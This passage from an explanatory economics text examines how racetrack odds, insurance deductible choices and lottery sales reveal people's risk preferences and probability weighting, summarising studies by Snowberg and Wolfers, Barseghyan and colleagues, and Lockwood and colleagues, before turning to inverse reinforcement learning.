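At American tracks, the bettors determine the odds. The track pools all the bets on which horse will win, keeps a share called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. If the take is 18 percent and a horse attracts 10 percent of the money, each $1 bet on it pays 0.82/0.10 = $8.20 if it wins. Odds of O/1 mean that a winning $1 bet returns the stake plus a profit of O dollars, so this horse's odds are 7.2/1. The horse with the lowest odds is the favourite, and horses with high odds are longshots.

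### Longshots lose the most

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, analysed 6.4 million horse starts in US races between 1992 and 2001. Bets on horses picked at random lost 23 percent of the money staked. Betting on the favourite in every race lost only 5.5 percent, while bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61 percent. R. M. Griffith first reported this pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, in 1949, and Snowberg and Wolfers found it in Britain and Australia too. The main exceptions come from about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan.

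Earlier studies found that bettors especially favored longshots in the last race of the day. Kahneman and Tversky took this as a sign that people who are losing will gamble to break even. Snowberg and Wolfers, using a much larger sample, found no significant difference between the last race and the others.

### Two explanations of the same odds

Suppose that all bettors are alike, bet $1 each, know every horse's chance of winning and maximise expected utility. If one horse looked like a better bet than the others, people would put money on it and its odds would shorten until it no longer did. Bettors must therefore find every horse equally attractive, and no better or worse than not betting. We can set the utility of losing the bet at 0 and the utility of not betting at 1. A horse with a chance p of winning at odds of O/1 then satisfies

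p × U(O) = 1, so U(O) = 1/p.

The odds and the win rates therefore reveal the whole utility function, one level of odds at a time.

Now suppose instead that bettors value money in proportion but treat a chance of p as if it were π(p). A winning $1 bet pays O + 1 dollars, including the stake, so

π(p) × (O + 1) = 1, and π(p) = 1/(O + 1).

The same data now give a weighting function. The table shows the results of both formulas for three horses. The calculations use the average loss of 18 percent that Snowberg and Wolfers report for odds between 4/1 and 9/1, and take 61 percent as the loss at exactly 100/1.

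| Odds | Average loss | Chance of winning | Utility of winning, if bettors know the chances | Weight on the chance, if they value money in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 | 18% | 16.4% | 6.1 | 20% |
| 9/1 | 18% | 8.2% | 12.2 | 10% |
| 100/1 | 61% | 0.39% | 259 | 0.99% |

On the first account, bettors love risk. A winning bet at 100/1 pays about 20 times as much as one at 4/1 but gives about 42 times as much utility, so the utility function is convex, as Friedman and Savage supposed for part of its range. On the second account, bettors misjudge chances. Part of each weight only reflects the track's take, but once an 18 percent take is removed, the weights on the 4/1 and 9/1 horses match their true chances, while the weight on the 100/1 horse is still about twice its true chance.

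Both accounts fit the average returns exactly, and would have fit any other returns just as well. If bets at 100/1 had lost only 30 percent on average, each account would have fit that loss with a differently shaped curve. Data of this kind therefore cannot show which account is correct.

A third account is equivalent to the first. Winning at long odds may bring a thrill, or bragging rights, on top of the money. If y is the utility of wealth, w is the bettor's wealth and b(O) is the thrill of winning at odds of O/1, the bet has an expected utility of

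p × (y(w + O) + b(O)) + (1 − p) × y(w − 1).

We can infer only the sum of y and b from bets. If utility rose in a straight line from its level at 4/1, the win at 100/1 would be worth about 123 units, not 259. The other 136 could come from convex utility, the thrill or any mixture of them. Snowberg and Wolfers make the same point about Conlisk's utility of gambling. To explain why people overpay for longshots, the pleasure of betting has to be greater for longshots. If a day at the races is equally fun whichever horse a person backs, that fun explains only why people bet at all.

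Snowberg and Wolfers call the second account "misperceptions", but they note that π could also represent a preference. Their method therefore cannot distinguish risk misperception from probability weighting. At best, it can separate both from convex utility and the thrill of winning.

The weights distort the chances only mildly. In the working-paper version of their study, Snowberg and Wolfers fitted Prelec's formula closely with an α of 0.928. Someone who applied that formula to the two purchases in the earlier example, and valued money in proportion to its amount, would pay up to about $162 for the $110 policy and about $11 for the $2 ticket. This distortion would be enough to explain both purchases if it extended to losses and to one-in-a-million chances, but Snowberg and Wolfers had too little data to estimate it for odds longer than 200/1.

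### Bets on two horses

To separate love of risk from misjudged chances, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at more complicated bets. An exacta pays only if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. For an exacta on A to win and B to come second, p(A) is the chance that A wins, p(B|A) is the chance that B comes second if A wins, and E is the odds of the exacta. O(A) is the odds on A in ordinary win betting, and O(B|A) is the odds that a horse with a chance p(B|A) of winning would have in the same kind of betting.

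Bettors who know the chances and love risk multiply the two probabilities, so p(A) × p(B|A) × U(E) = 1. Since each chance equals 1 divided by the utility of winning at the matching odds,

U(E) = U(O(A)) × U(O(B|A)).

Bettors who misjudge chances are assumed to judge each step separately, so π(p(A)) × π(p(B|A)) × (E + 1) = 1, which gives

E = (O(A) + 1) × (O(B|A) + 1) − 1.

Both formulas need the chance that B comes second. The usual estimate takes the winner out of the race and compares B with the horses that are left:

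p(B|A) = p(B) / (1 − p(A)).

Snowberg and Wolfers illustrate the test with a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse, adjusting the figures slightly to ignore the take. The horses then win 1 race in 5 and 1 race in 10. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse has a chance of 0.1/0.8, or 1 in 8, of coming second, which corresponds to odds of 7/1. Bettors who misjudge chances should therefore accept exacta odds of 5 × 8 − 1 = 39, or 39/1. For the reverse order, the same calculation gives 10 × 4.5 − 1 = 44, or 44/1. The actual odds averaged 39/1 and 44/1.

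If bettors love risk, they should accept odds shorter than 39/1 on this exacta, which wins 1 time in 40. In ordinary win betting, they accept 39/1 on horses that win only 1 race in 54. If they do so because they like large prizes, they should be just as keen on an exacta with the same prize, and this one wins more often. Snowberg and Wolfers found that an exponential utility curve fits the win bets reasonably well. That curve implies odds of about 30/1 for this exacta and about 33/1 for the same two horses in reverse order.

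The two accounts make different predictions about the exacta because it combines two moderate chances into a small one. Bettors judge chances of 1 in 5 and 1 in 8 fairly accurately, so they should make little error if they judge each step separately. A bettor who loves risk, however, cares about the size of the final prize, regardless of how many steps lead to it.

### How well each account predicts the prices

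Snowberg and Wolfers compared the predictions with the recorded payouts for exactas, quinellas and trifectas. A quinella names the first two horses in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. The errors in the table are percentages of the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged chances | How often misjudged chances came closer |
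|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Misjudged chances explained prices better than love of risk did for every type of bet, but only slightly better for quinellas, and its errors were still large. Neither account explained the prices well when the horses had long odds. The ranking held when Snowberg and Wolfers replaced the formula for second place with the actual frequency of second places. Misjudged chances then came closer for 57.1 percent of exactas, 51.3 percent of quinellas and 69.6 percent of trifectas.

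A stricter test compares the exacta and quinella prices from the same race. Suppose the 4/1 and 9/1 horses take the first two places and the quinella pays 20/1. If the 4/1 horse wins, the exacta pays 39/1. An observer who attributes the odds to love of risk infers that this exacta had a 1.8 percent chance and the quinella a 4.6 percent chance. This implies that if these two horses finished first and second, the 4/1 horse had only about a 40 percent chance of being first. If the 9/1 horse wins, the exacta pays 44/1, and the same reasoning gives the 4/1 horse about a 65 percent chance. The observer therefore gives the 4/1 horse a lower chance of winning when it wins than when it loses.

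Across 60,288 races, the predictions based on love of risk were negatively related to which of the two horses won, while those based on misjudged chances were positively related. This result does not depend on any formula for second place.

### What the exacta test rules out

Bettors who misjudge chances could instead multiply 1/5 by 1/8, see that the exacta has a 1 in 40 chance, and only then misjudge that chance. Snowberg and Wolfers show that these bettors would accept the same odds as bettors who love risk. We already know from win bets what odds people accept on a horse with a 1 in 40 chance. Anyone who treats the exacta as equivalent to that horse will accept those odds on the exacta too, whether the reason is convex utility, a thrill or a distorted weight.

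The test therefore counts against any theory of the win odds that assumes people reduce a compound bet to a single chance, not just convex utility. The remaining explanation is that people distort the chance of each step separately. Laboratory experiments by Colin Camerer and Teck Hua Ho also suggest that people do not reduce compound bets to simple ones.

The formula may also have succeeded for another reason. A bettor could put $1 on the first horse at 4/1 and, if it won, put the whole $5 on a second horse at 7/1. If that horse also won, the bettor would collect $40, the same as a winning $1 exacta pays at 39/1. Bettors who price exactas this way would produce the same exacta odds even if love of risk explained the odds on single horses. The test is therefore strong evidence that bettors treat an exacta as two successive bets, but weaker evidence about why they like longshots.

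### What win bets alone can reveal

The equivalence holds for average returns at each level of odds, which ignore differences between races. Horses at the same odds can have different chances of winning in different races, because the take and the other horses vary. Suppose two races each have a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse. Under expected utility, with the utility of losing set at 0, p × U(O) must be the same for every horse in a race. If the 4/1 horse is twice as likely to win as the 9/1 horse in one race, it must therefore be twice as likely in the other. Under pure probability weighting, the ratio of the two horses' weights must stay the same across races, but the ratio of their chances can change. Win bets from enough races could therefore separate the two explanations. But the calculations were so demanding that earlier researchers also had to assume particular shapes for the utility and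 weighting curves.

Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating preferences under risk*, used data from 34,443 British races and assumed that all bettors were identical. They required every horse in a race to be equally attractive at its odds. Since the chances of winning add up to 1, they could calculate each horse's chance for any candidate utility function. They looked for the function that made the actual winners most probable. Rank-dependent weighting fitted hardly any better than expected utility, while cumulative prospect theory fitted better.

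The improvement came, unexpectedly, from how bettors judge the chance of losing. In their later survey, *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (2005), the two economists explain that bettors markedly exaggerate this chance but barely distort the chance of winning. Suppose bettors judge chances of winning correctly but treat an even chance of losing as 55 percent and a 99 percent chance of losing as 99 percent. If they value money in proportion to its amount and the bookmaker takes no margin, they will back the horse with an even chance only at odds of at least 1.1/1, which give an average profit of 5 percent. They will back the longshot at odds that give no average profit. Favourites are then the better bet because bettors are too afraid of losing on them, which can happen even if bettors do not love risk.

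Jullien and Salanié point out that a bettor who judges all the chances correctly, but finds it less fun to back a favourite, would make the same choices this account predicts. They also warn that people who go to the races are probably among the keenest on risk, so estimates from the track set an upper limit on how much risk ordinary people would accept.

Other studies of win bets have reached different conclusions. According to Snowberg and Wolfers, Amit Gandhi's unpublished *Rational Expectations at the Racetrack* (2007) favoured an explanation based on preferences. Charpin repeated Jullien and Salanié's analysis with French bets from 2013 to 2015 and found that rank-dependent weighting and cumulative prospect theory fitted better than expected utility.

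In *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences* (2019), Chiappori, Salanié, Gandhi and colleagues dropped the assumption that bettors are identical. They assumed that bettors stake equal amounts, care only about what their own bet may pay, and base their choices on the true chances, though they may give those chances more or less weight. They also assumed that all bettors can be ranked on a single scale, from the keenest on favourites to the keenest on longshots. If three horses attract 50, 30 and 20 percent of the money, the bettor halfway along this scale is undecided between the favourite and the second horse, and the bettor 80 percent of the way along is undecided between the second and third. Each race therefore reveals something about the preferences of bettors at a few points on the scale, and many races together can reveal the whole range.

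The group tested several models of bettors' behaviour on 26,525 American races, using flexible curves instead of standard shapes. The scores below, which include a penalty for extra parameters, measure how much better each model fitted than one in which bettors care only about the average payout.

| Behaviour model | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Probability weighting only, identical bettors | 29.7 |
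| Expected utility, identical bettors | 49.9 |
| Expected utility, bettors differ | 56.7 |
| Utility curve and probability weighting, identical bettors | 61.2 |
| General model in which odds and chances can interact, identical bettors | 73.1 |

Expected utility fit win bets better than probability weighting alone, the reverse of what Snowberg and Wolfers found for exactas. Models that allowed for both did best. Utility curves of the standard shapes did not fit, because the estimated bettor was slightly risk-averse at odds of around 6/1 and risk-seeking at shorter and longer odds.

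Allowing for differences between bettors added surprisingly little, but this may be because the bettors were ranked on a single scale. In the expected utility model with differing bettors, the estimates violated the assumed ranking for more than half of the undecided bettors. Chiappori and colleagues suggest that either expected utility is wrong or people differ in more than one way. Their model also leaves out disagreement among bettors about which horse will win.

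### When bettors disagree

Disagreement alone can produce the bias, even if people are right on average. For example, a race might have a favourite with a 95 percent chance of winning and a longshot with a 5 percent chance. Everyone bets $1, values each extra dollar equally and backs the horse they think is better value, and the track takes no cut. Opinions of the longshot's chance are spread evenly from 0 to 10 percent, so the average is right.

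A person backs the longshot if they think its chance is greater than its share of the money. If its share is s, the proportion of people who think so is (0.10 − s)/0.10. In equilibrium this proportion must itself equal s, which gives

s = 0.10/1.10 ≈ 0.091.

The longshot attracts 9.1 percent of the money and runs at 10/1, although fair odds would be 19/1. Its backers lose 45 percent on average, while backers of the favourite gain 4.5 percent. A few optimists are enough to set the longshot's odds. An observer who assumed that all bettors were identical would conclude that everyone either loves risk or gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 9.1 percent, though neither is true of the bettors in this example.

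In *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012) used racing data to estimate a model in which bettors hold different beliefs about the horses' chances. About 70 percent of bettors have almost exactly correct beliefs, and the rest have much more scattered ones. The model fit the odds substantially better than models based on love of risk or cumulative prospect theory. Only about 5 percent of its bettors would choose an extreme longshot over an average horse, but their money is enough to produce the bias. *It takes all sorts*, a simulation study of a market in which bookmakers offer fixed odds, also finds that a mix of different kinds of bettor explains the bias better.

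The best evidence for disagreement among bettors comes from races for horses with no racing record. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial found a much stronger bias in these races than in races between experienced horses at the same track on the same day. Bettors know less about new horses, so their opinions should vary more. Neither a taste for risk nor a fixed way of weighting known chances obviously explains the difference.

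Bettors' scattered beliefs may come partly from the track itself. Before betting begins, American tracks publish a forecast of each horse's final odds. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) shows that the bias can arise because some bettors believe these forecasts, even if no one loves risk or overweights small chances. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that tracks mislead bettors deliberately. If the forecasts lead naive bettors to avoid the favourites, the favourites become good value for well-informed bettors, who then bet more, and the track takes a share of the extra bets.

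In *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, the bias arises even though bettors use their information correctly, because they have to bet before they see the final odds. Heavy betting on a horse is a sign that other people had favourable information about it, so its chance of winning is better than its odds suggest. The reverse is true of a horse that attracted little money. If people could revise their bets after seeing the final odds, the bias would disappear.

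Where bookmakers set the odds, as in Jullien and Salanié's British races, those odds also depend on the bookmakers' attitudes to risk. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2024) models competing bookmakers and bettors whose estimates of the chances are right on average. The bookmakers' margin drives away more backers of favourites than of longshots, which leaves the bookmakers exposed to large payouts. If they dislike that risk, they shorten the odds on longshots. Anyone who attributed those odds entirely to the bettors would mistake the bookmakers' caution for the bettors' love of risk.

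## What do insurance and lottery records add?

Racetrack odds combine everyone's bets, so researchers have to infer what kinds of bettor produced them. An insurer's files show what each household chose, what else it could have chosen and what every option cost. Lottery sales figures also combine many people's choices, but lotteries sometimes change their prizes and prices in ways that resemble an experiment.

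### Choosing a deductible

A deductible is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays. If a repair costs $2,000, a policy with a $500 deductible pays $1,500 and a policy with a $1,000 deductible pays $1,000. Choosing the lower deductible is therefore like insuring against a loss of $500, and concave utility poorly explains why people insure against losses that small.

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues used the records of a large US insurer in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013). They focused on 4,170 households that first bought both car and home insurance from the company in the same year, either 2005 or 2006. Each household chose three deductibles, one for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. The researchers looked only at these first choices because people may renew a policy without reconsidering it.

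The records do not show how likely each household thought a claim was. The researchers estimated each household's actual chance of a claim from its characteristics and claims, using more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance. On average, a household had a 6.9 percent chance of a collision claim in a year, a 2.1 percent chance of another car claim and an 8.4 percent chance of a home claim. The main analysis assumes that households know these chances, apart from any distortion that shows up in their choices.

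### Why three options are better than two

Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a claim and pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible. It would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500, although the change saves it only $25 on average. Two explanations fit this price, as in the earlier example of full insurance. The household might have a straight utility curve and give the chance a weight of 10 percent, or it might have a strongly concave curve and give the chance a weight of 5 percent.

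A household's willingness to pay for a further cut in the deductible, from $500 to $250, can distinguish the two explanations. A household that overweights the chance of a loss would pay another $25, because the second cut is half the size of the first. A household with concave utility would pay only $18.61, because the last dollars of a large loss hurt it most and the first cut has already removed them.

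Households choose a deductible at the premiums they are offered, but they do not report the most they would pay. Households with the same risk face different premiums, partly because of discounts, and risk also varies between households, partly because of where they live. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that some of these differences are unrelated to attitudes to risk. Under this assumption, differences in premiums at a given level of risk reveal both the utility curve and the weight, and differences in risk reveal how the weight changes with the probability.

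In their model, the value of a policy with premium p and deductible d is

−(p + Ωd) − (r/2) × ((1 − Ω)p² + Ω(p + d)²),

where Ω is the weight on the chance of a claim and r measures how concave the utility curve is. The first part is the average cost, calculated with the weight instead of the true chance. The second part is the extra harm from bearing risk, which disappears when r is zero. The model also adds random noise, because similar households often choose different deductibles.

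### How much weight households give to a claim

The researchers did not assume any of the usual weighting formulas. The table compares their estimates with the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses in 1992.

| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | Weight from the 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 7.5% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

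The two sets of weights are similar in this range, but they diverge as the chance gets smaller. The weight from the 1992 formula falls to zero, while the estimated weight seems to level off at around 6 percent. The difference is largest for chances below 1 percent, but the evidence there is weakest because few households had a chance of a claim that low.

These weights are large enough to explain why people buy small insurance policies. As shown earlier, concave utility cannot justify paying $40 to insure against a 5 percent chance of losing $500. But if a buyer gives that 5 percent chance a weight of 11.1 percent, the policy is worth about $56 to them, even if their utility curve is straight.

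Concave utility matters much less once the model includes these weights. Without them, the best estimate of r is 0.0129, which implies that a dollar is worth about 14 times as much to a household after it loses $1,000 as before. This is the kind of implausible result that Rabin's theorem predicts. With the weights, r falls to 0.00064, and a dollar is worth only about 1.6 times as much after the loss.

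The model with concave utility and no weights also exaggerates how strongly households respond to risk. Suppose a household pays a $200 premium for a policy with a $1,000 deductible and could lower the deductible to $500. As its chance of a claim rises from 2 to 10 percent, the most it would pay for the lower deductible rises from about $34 to $131 in this model, but only from about $57 to $104 under the full estimates.

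Even the full model predicts any one household's choices only roughly. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated choices with and without random noise, the two sets matched only about half the time, although they usually differed by no more than one deductible option.

### What the deductibles leave open

Loss aversion alone cannot explain these weights. In the formula given earlier, Λ, the strength of loss aversion, has to be about 3.2 to give a 2 percent chance a weight of 8.3 percent. A 10 percent chance would then have a weight of about 39 percent, far above the estimate of 15.6 percent. A mixture of loss aversion and probability weighting would still fit, but the data do not determine the proportions.

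The data also cannot distinguish probability weighting from risk misperception. Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a claim. It will choose the same deductible at every premium whether it believes the chance is 11.1 percent or knows the true chance but gives it a weight of 11.1 percent. Misperception is plausible because few people know how likely they are to make a claim.

In the table, the estimated weight is always about six percentage points higher than the true chance, so a household that judged its risk correctly, but would pay six cents a year to get rid of each dollar of deductible, would make nearly the same choices. It might dread an unexpected bill, however unlikely.

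### Two losses instead of one

In a second study, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) show that weighting and misperception are indistinguishable when a household faces one possible loss, but can lead to different choices when it faces two. The difference comes from rank dependence, which means that the weight on a loss depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The household's choice of deductibles affects that ranking because it determines which loss is worse.

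Suppose a household has a car policy and a home policy, each with a 9.1 percent chance of a claim, and ignores the small chance of claims on both. If it misperceives the risk, it might treat each chance as 14.7 percent. Those beliefs stay the same whatever deductibles it chooses.

Under rank-dependent weighting, the claim with the larger deductible is the worst outcome. With the weighting curve used in the study, its weight is w(9.1%), or about 14.7 percent. The other claim has a weight of

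w(18.2%) − w(9.1%),

which is only about 4 percent. If the household changes its deductibles so that the other claim becomes the more expensive one, the two weights swap.

Rank-dependent weighting gives the household a reason to choose equal deductibles. Suppose both are $500 and utility is a straight line. Lowering the car deductible to $250 is worth about $37 to a household that misperceives the risk, but only about $11 to one that uses rank-dependent weighting, because the car claim becomes the smaller loss and its weight drops. Raising the car deductible to $1,000 would make the car claim the larger loss, so the second household would want about $74 off its premium in return.

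Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 households choosing between deductibles of $100, $250, $500 and $1,000 for each of two losses. The correlation between a household's two deductibles was 0.05 when households misperceived the risks and 0.70 when they weighted the probabilities. The misperception model that best fit the choices of the households that weighted probabilities produced a correlation of only 0.03, so misperceptions of the same general form could not reproduce the high correlation seen with weighting.

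These households are simulated, and real ones may be harder to classify. The test works only if people consider their policies together, whereas the main study assumed that they choose each deductible separately. If a household considers one policy at a time, it faces only one loss at a time, and we again can't tell the two explanations apart. Some people may also choose a $500 deductible on every policy out of habit, which would produce matching deductibles without any weighting.

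The test also assumes rank dependence. Under original prospect theory, which ignores rank, a person who weights probabilities would behave just like one who misperceives them. If rank matters as little as Bernheim and Sprenger's disputed experiments suggest, unrelated deductibles would not be evidence of false beliefs.

### Bigger jackpots and dearer tickets

Lotteries offer several prizes at once, so researchers can use sales to learn which prizes matter to players. In the 2023 manuscript of their study, Lockwood and colleagues examined three kinds of change across 2,035 Mega Millions and Powerball draws between June 2010 and February 2020.

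If nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over and makes the next jackpot larger. Strong sales also make the jackpot larger, so simply comparing sales with jackpots would confuse cause and effect. But whether anyone picks the winning numbers depends on luck. The researchers therefore compared each jackpot with the size they would have predicted before the previous draw, and used only the difference due to luck.

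In most states, Powerball's second prize is a fixed $1 million. In California, it depends on ticket sales because state law does not let the lottery bet against its players. The California prize also rolls over when nobody wins, and during 2014 it ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million.

The third kind of change was in ticket price. Powerball raised its price from $1 to $2 in January 2012, and Mega Millions did the same in October 2017. Both games offered larger jackpots after the increases, and the researchers accounted for this.

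The table shows the change in the natural logarithm of sales for each extra dollar. For the prizes, the extra dollar is in average winnings per ticket, not in the prize itself.

| What rises by $1 | Response of sales | Practical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average jackpot winnings per ticket | 1.73 | Another 10 cents raises sales by about 19% |
| Average second-prize winnings per ticket | 0.08, not clearly different from zero | Another 10 cents raises sales by less than 1% |
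| Ticket price | −0.52 | Another $1 cuts sales by about 40% |

By the same measure, taking 10 cents off the price would raise sales by only about 5 percent. Players therefore respond over three times as strongly to the jackpot as to the price. Lockwood and colleagues report the same pattern in the version they published in 2025.

Lottery records show that players respond more to a larger jackpot than to a price cut of equal expected value, but concave utility predicts the opposite. A lower price saves every player money, while a larger jackpot gives more money only to someone who has already become a multimillionaire. For utility alone to explain the stronger response to jackpots, an extra dollar would have to be worth more than three times as much to the winner as to the same person before the draw.

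A small survey counts against the idea that people find each extra million more valuable than the last. Researchers asked 200 people to choose between certain sums and gambles, such as a certain $110 million and an even chance of $200 million. People who valued money that way should have been keen to gamble, but only 2 percent chose the gamble when the sums were this large. The choices were hypothetical, however.

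### Where the figure of 221 comes from

The researchers inferred decision weights by comparing the responses to prizes and to the price. Cutting the price by $1 is worth $1 to a buyer. To raise the average winnings from a prize by $1, the lottery has to raise the prize by 1/p dollars, where p is the chance of winning it. If the prize has a decision weight of W, this change is worth (W/p) × m, where m is the value of a dollar to the winner as a fraction of its value before the draw. Therefore

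response to the prize ÷ response to a price cut = (W/p) × m.

For the jackpot, the left side is about 3.4, or about 4.8 if winners pay 30 percent of the prize in tax. The researchers assumed that utility is the logarithm of lifetime wealth, which makes a dollar about 1/46 as valuable to a jackpot winner. The weight on the jackpot then has to be 4.8 × 46, or about 221 times its true chance. (An appendix to the manuscript gives 311.)

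Most of this large number comes from the assumption about utility. If people valued money in proportion to its amount, m would be 1, and the weight would be only 4.8 times the true chance. Lockwood and colleagues argue that utility much less concave than a logarithm would make tickets worth too little for people to buy. If value were proportional, the jackpot on an average $2 ticket would be worth only about $1.04 to the buyer.

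But a dollar's worth of fun would account for most of the gap. If the fun doesn't depend on the jackpot's size, it makes people more willing to buy a ticket without affecting how they compare a larger jackpot with a lower price. The sales figures could therefore come from people who give the jackpot enormous weight and get no fun from playing, or from people who give it modest weight and enjoy the game.

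The researchers say the weight could reflect more than a distortion of probability, such as daydreams that become more enjoyable as the jackpot grows or the news coverage that very large jackpots attract.

### Why the usual formulas fail

Whatever its source, the weight on the jackpot does not fit the usual weighting formulas. They make the weight rise very steeply just above zero, so if the jackpot gets a large weight, the second prize should too. For example, if we adjust the 1992 formula to weight the Powerball jackpot at 221 times its true chance, it weights the second prize at about 84 times its true chance. Sales hardly respond to the second prize, but with these weights they should respond to it even more strongly than to the jackpot, because its winners are less rich and so an extra dollar is worth more to them.

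A more flexible version of Prelec's formula can fit both prizes, but it wrongly implies that a person would pay no more than $1 for a 90 percent chance of winning $100.

Lockwood and colleagues found a better fit with a neo-additive weighting function, which is a straight line with a jump at zero:

w(p) = b₀ + b₁p for any p between 0 and 1, and w(0) = 0.

In a lottery with several prizes, rank dependence applies the whole jump to the best one. The jackpot has a weight of b₀ + b₁p, while every smaller prize has a weight of b₁p. The estimates were 0.000000755 for b₀ and 0.35 for b₁. Players treat the Powerball jackpot, which has a chance of about 1 in 292 million, as if its chance were 1 in 1.3 million. They give each smaller prize a weight of only about a third of its probability. The jackpot has about 25 times the weight of the second prize, even though it is 25 times less likely.

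Ignorance could also explain why sales do not respond to the second prize. Lotteries advertise the jackpot on billboards, but Californians have to work out the next second prize from the results of the previous draw. People who do not know that the prize has risen cannot respond to it, however much weight they would give it. Lockwood and colleagues point out that lotteries have been moving money from the middle prizes to the jackpot, which suggests that operators also think players care less about the second prize. A better test would be to advertise an unusually large second prize as heavily as the jackpot.

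### What players believe and enjoy

To find out how much of the weight people give the jackpot comes from mistakes, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of Americans in April 2020 and contacted them again a year later. The first survey produced 2,879 usable responses. People reported how much they spent on lottery tickets, how much they enjoyed playing and whether they thought they played too much. They also answered questions about finance and probability.

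People spent more if they scored poorly on those questions or said they played too much. The researchers predicted that spending would fall by 43 percent if everyone had perfect self-control, scored as well as the best respondents and held correct beliefs about what lotteries pay out.

That is a statistical prediction, not a measured effect of correcting people's mistakes. People who do badly on probability questions may also differ in other ways that make them play more. The answers about self-control are also hard to interpret, since people may say they play too much because they spend a lot on tickets. The estimate of the total fall is more stable than the estimates of how much each cause contributes. When the researchers used the second survey to correct for unreliable answers, the predicted fall was similar, at 47 percent, but statistical mistakes no longer had a clear link with spending.

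The best test of risk misperception is a survey question about the share of ticket spending that lotteries return as prizes. The average answer was 29 percent, while the true figure was 60 percent. On this measure, people underestimate what lottery tickets return, and the researchers predicted that correcting this belief would increase spending. However, some respondents may have been thinking of Mega Millions and Powerball, for which 29 percent is about right.

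This makes it unlikely that players literally believe the jackpot is 221 times as likely as it is. If they did, they should expect a $2 Powerball ticket to return almost $70 on average. Someone who never does the calculation could still hold both beliefs. Respondents got 69 percent of the questions about average winnings wrong, so many people might not notice the contradiction.

Enjoyment was closely related to lottery spending. The measures of bias explained 16 percent of the variation in spending between people. Adding questions about attitudes to risk, how much fun the lottery seemed and how much people liked imagining a win raised this to 36 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from the questions about enjoyment, since stated attitudes to risk had almost no link with spending. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery*, Benjamin Lockwood says he started the project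 sceptical of lotteries and became convinced that people really enjoy them.

The published abstract attributes the other 57 percent of spending to factors such as enjoyment and anticipation. But that figure is what remains after subtracting the measured biases, so it also includes any mistakes the survey missed.

### Does a model fitted in one setting work in another?

The decision weights estimated so far do not transfer well from one setting to another, which suggests that they are not a fixed trait like height. A 2 percent chance has a weight of 8.3 percent in the insurance study, but only about 2.9 percent under the curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to racetrack odds. Barseghyan and colleagues also cite a study of insurance for home telephone wiring that found little evidence of weighting.

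The insurance and lottery studies have one finding in common, that even a very small chance gets some minimum weight. But the minimum is about 6 percent for an insurance claim and 0.0000755 percent for a jackpot, which is about 80,000 times smaller. People may weight gains and losses differently, and the insurance data contain few very small risks. Even so, no single curve of this kind could describe both sets of choices.

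The lottery estimates do not even explain the simpler $2 ticket in the earlier example. The neo-additive formula gives its one-in-a-million chance a weight of only about 1.1 in a million. Unless utility is convex or playing is fun, the ticket is worth at most $1.10, so the person should not buy it.

These comparisons involve different people as well as different choices. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (2022), Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor avoided this problem by studying the same 1,730 people throughout. They measured each person's utility curve, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty. They then used these measurements in 17 standard models, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, to predict 12 insurance choices with different prices and chances of loss.

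All 17 models predicted the choices poorly, and many did worse than guessing at random. The choices were fairly coherent and correlated somewhat with the measured attitudes, so they were not random. According to the summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the models predicted the opposite of how people responded to changes in the chance of loss. The models also overstated how sensitive people were to price. Methods that reduced the predicted response to price were more promising.

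This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a person's risk attitudes in a short experiment and then choose insurance for them. If cautious people tend to buy more insurance, the measurements can still help identify likely buyers, even if the model wrongly predicts the effect of a new price.

Real insurance choices are also partly consistent and partly inconsistent. In 2011, Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested whether households' choices of car and home deductibles could reflect the same attitude to risk, assuming that households maximize expected utility. They rejected that hypothesis and found that many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

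In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues asked the less demanding question of whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one area also did so in others. They examined five kinds of insurance that employees chose through work, along with how they invested their retirement savings. People who chose more cover of one kind, such as dental, tended to choose more of the others, such as disability, but their insurance choices were much more weakly linked to how they invested. In a simple model, at most about 30 percent of employees made choices that could be consistent across all six areas.

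## How much of a reward can be recovered when the model of behaviour is right?

Measures of people's attitudes to risk predict their insurance choices poorly, perhaps because the models that link the two are wrong about how people choose. But even with the right model, many different reward functions may fit everything a person does. This may be true even if an observer knows the exact rule that turns the person's rewards into choices, knows what the person expects each action to lead to, and can watch them for as long as necessary.

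### Saving or playing

IRL usually deals with sequences of choices in which each choice affects what happens later. Computer scientists model such a sequence as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, actions, rewards r(s, a) and discount factor β described earlier, together with the probability p(s′|s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

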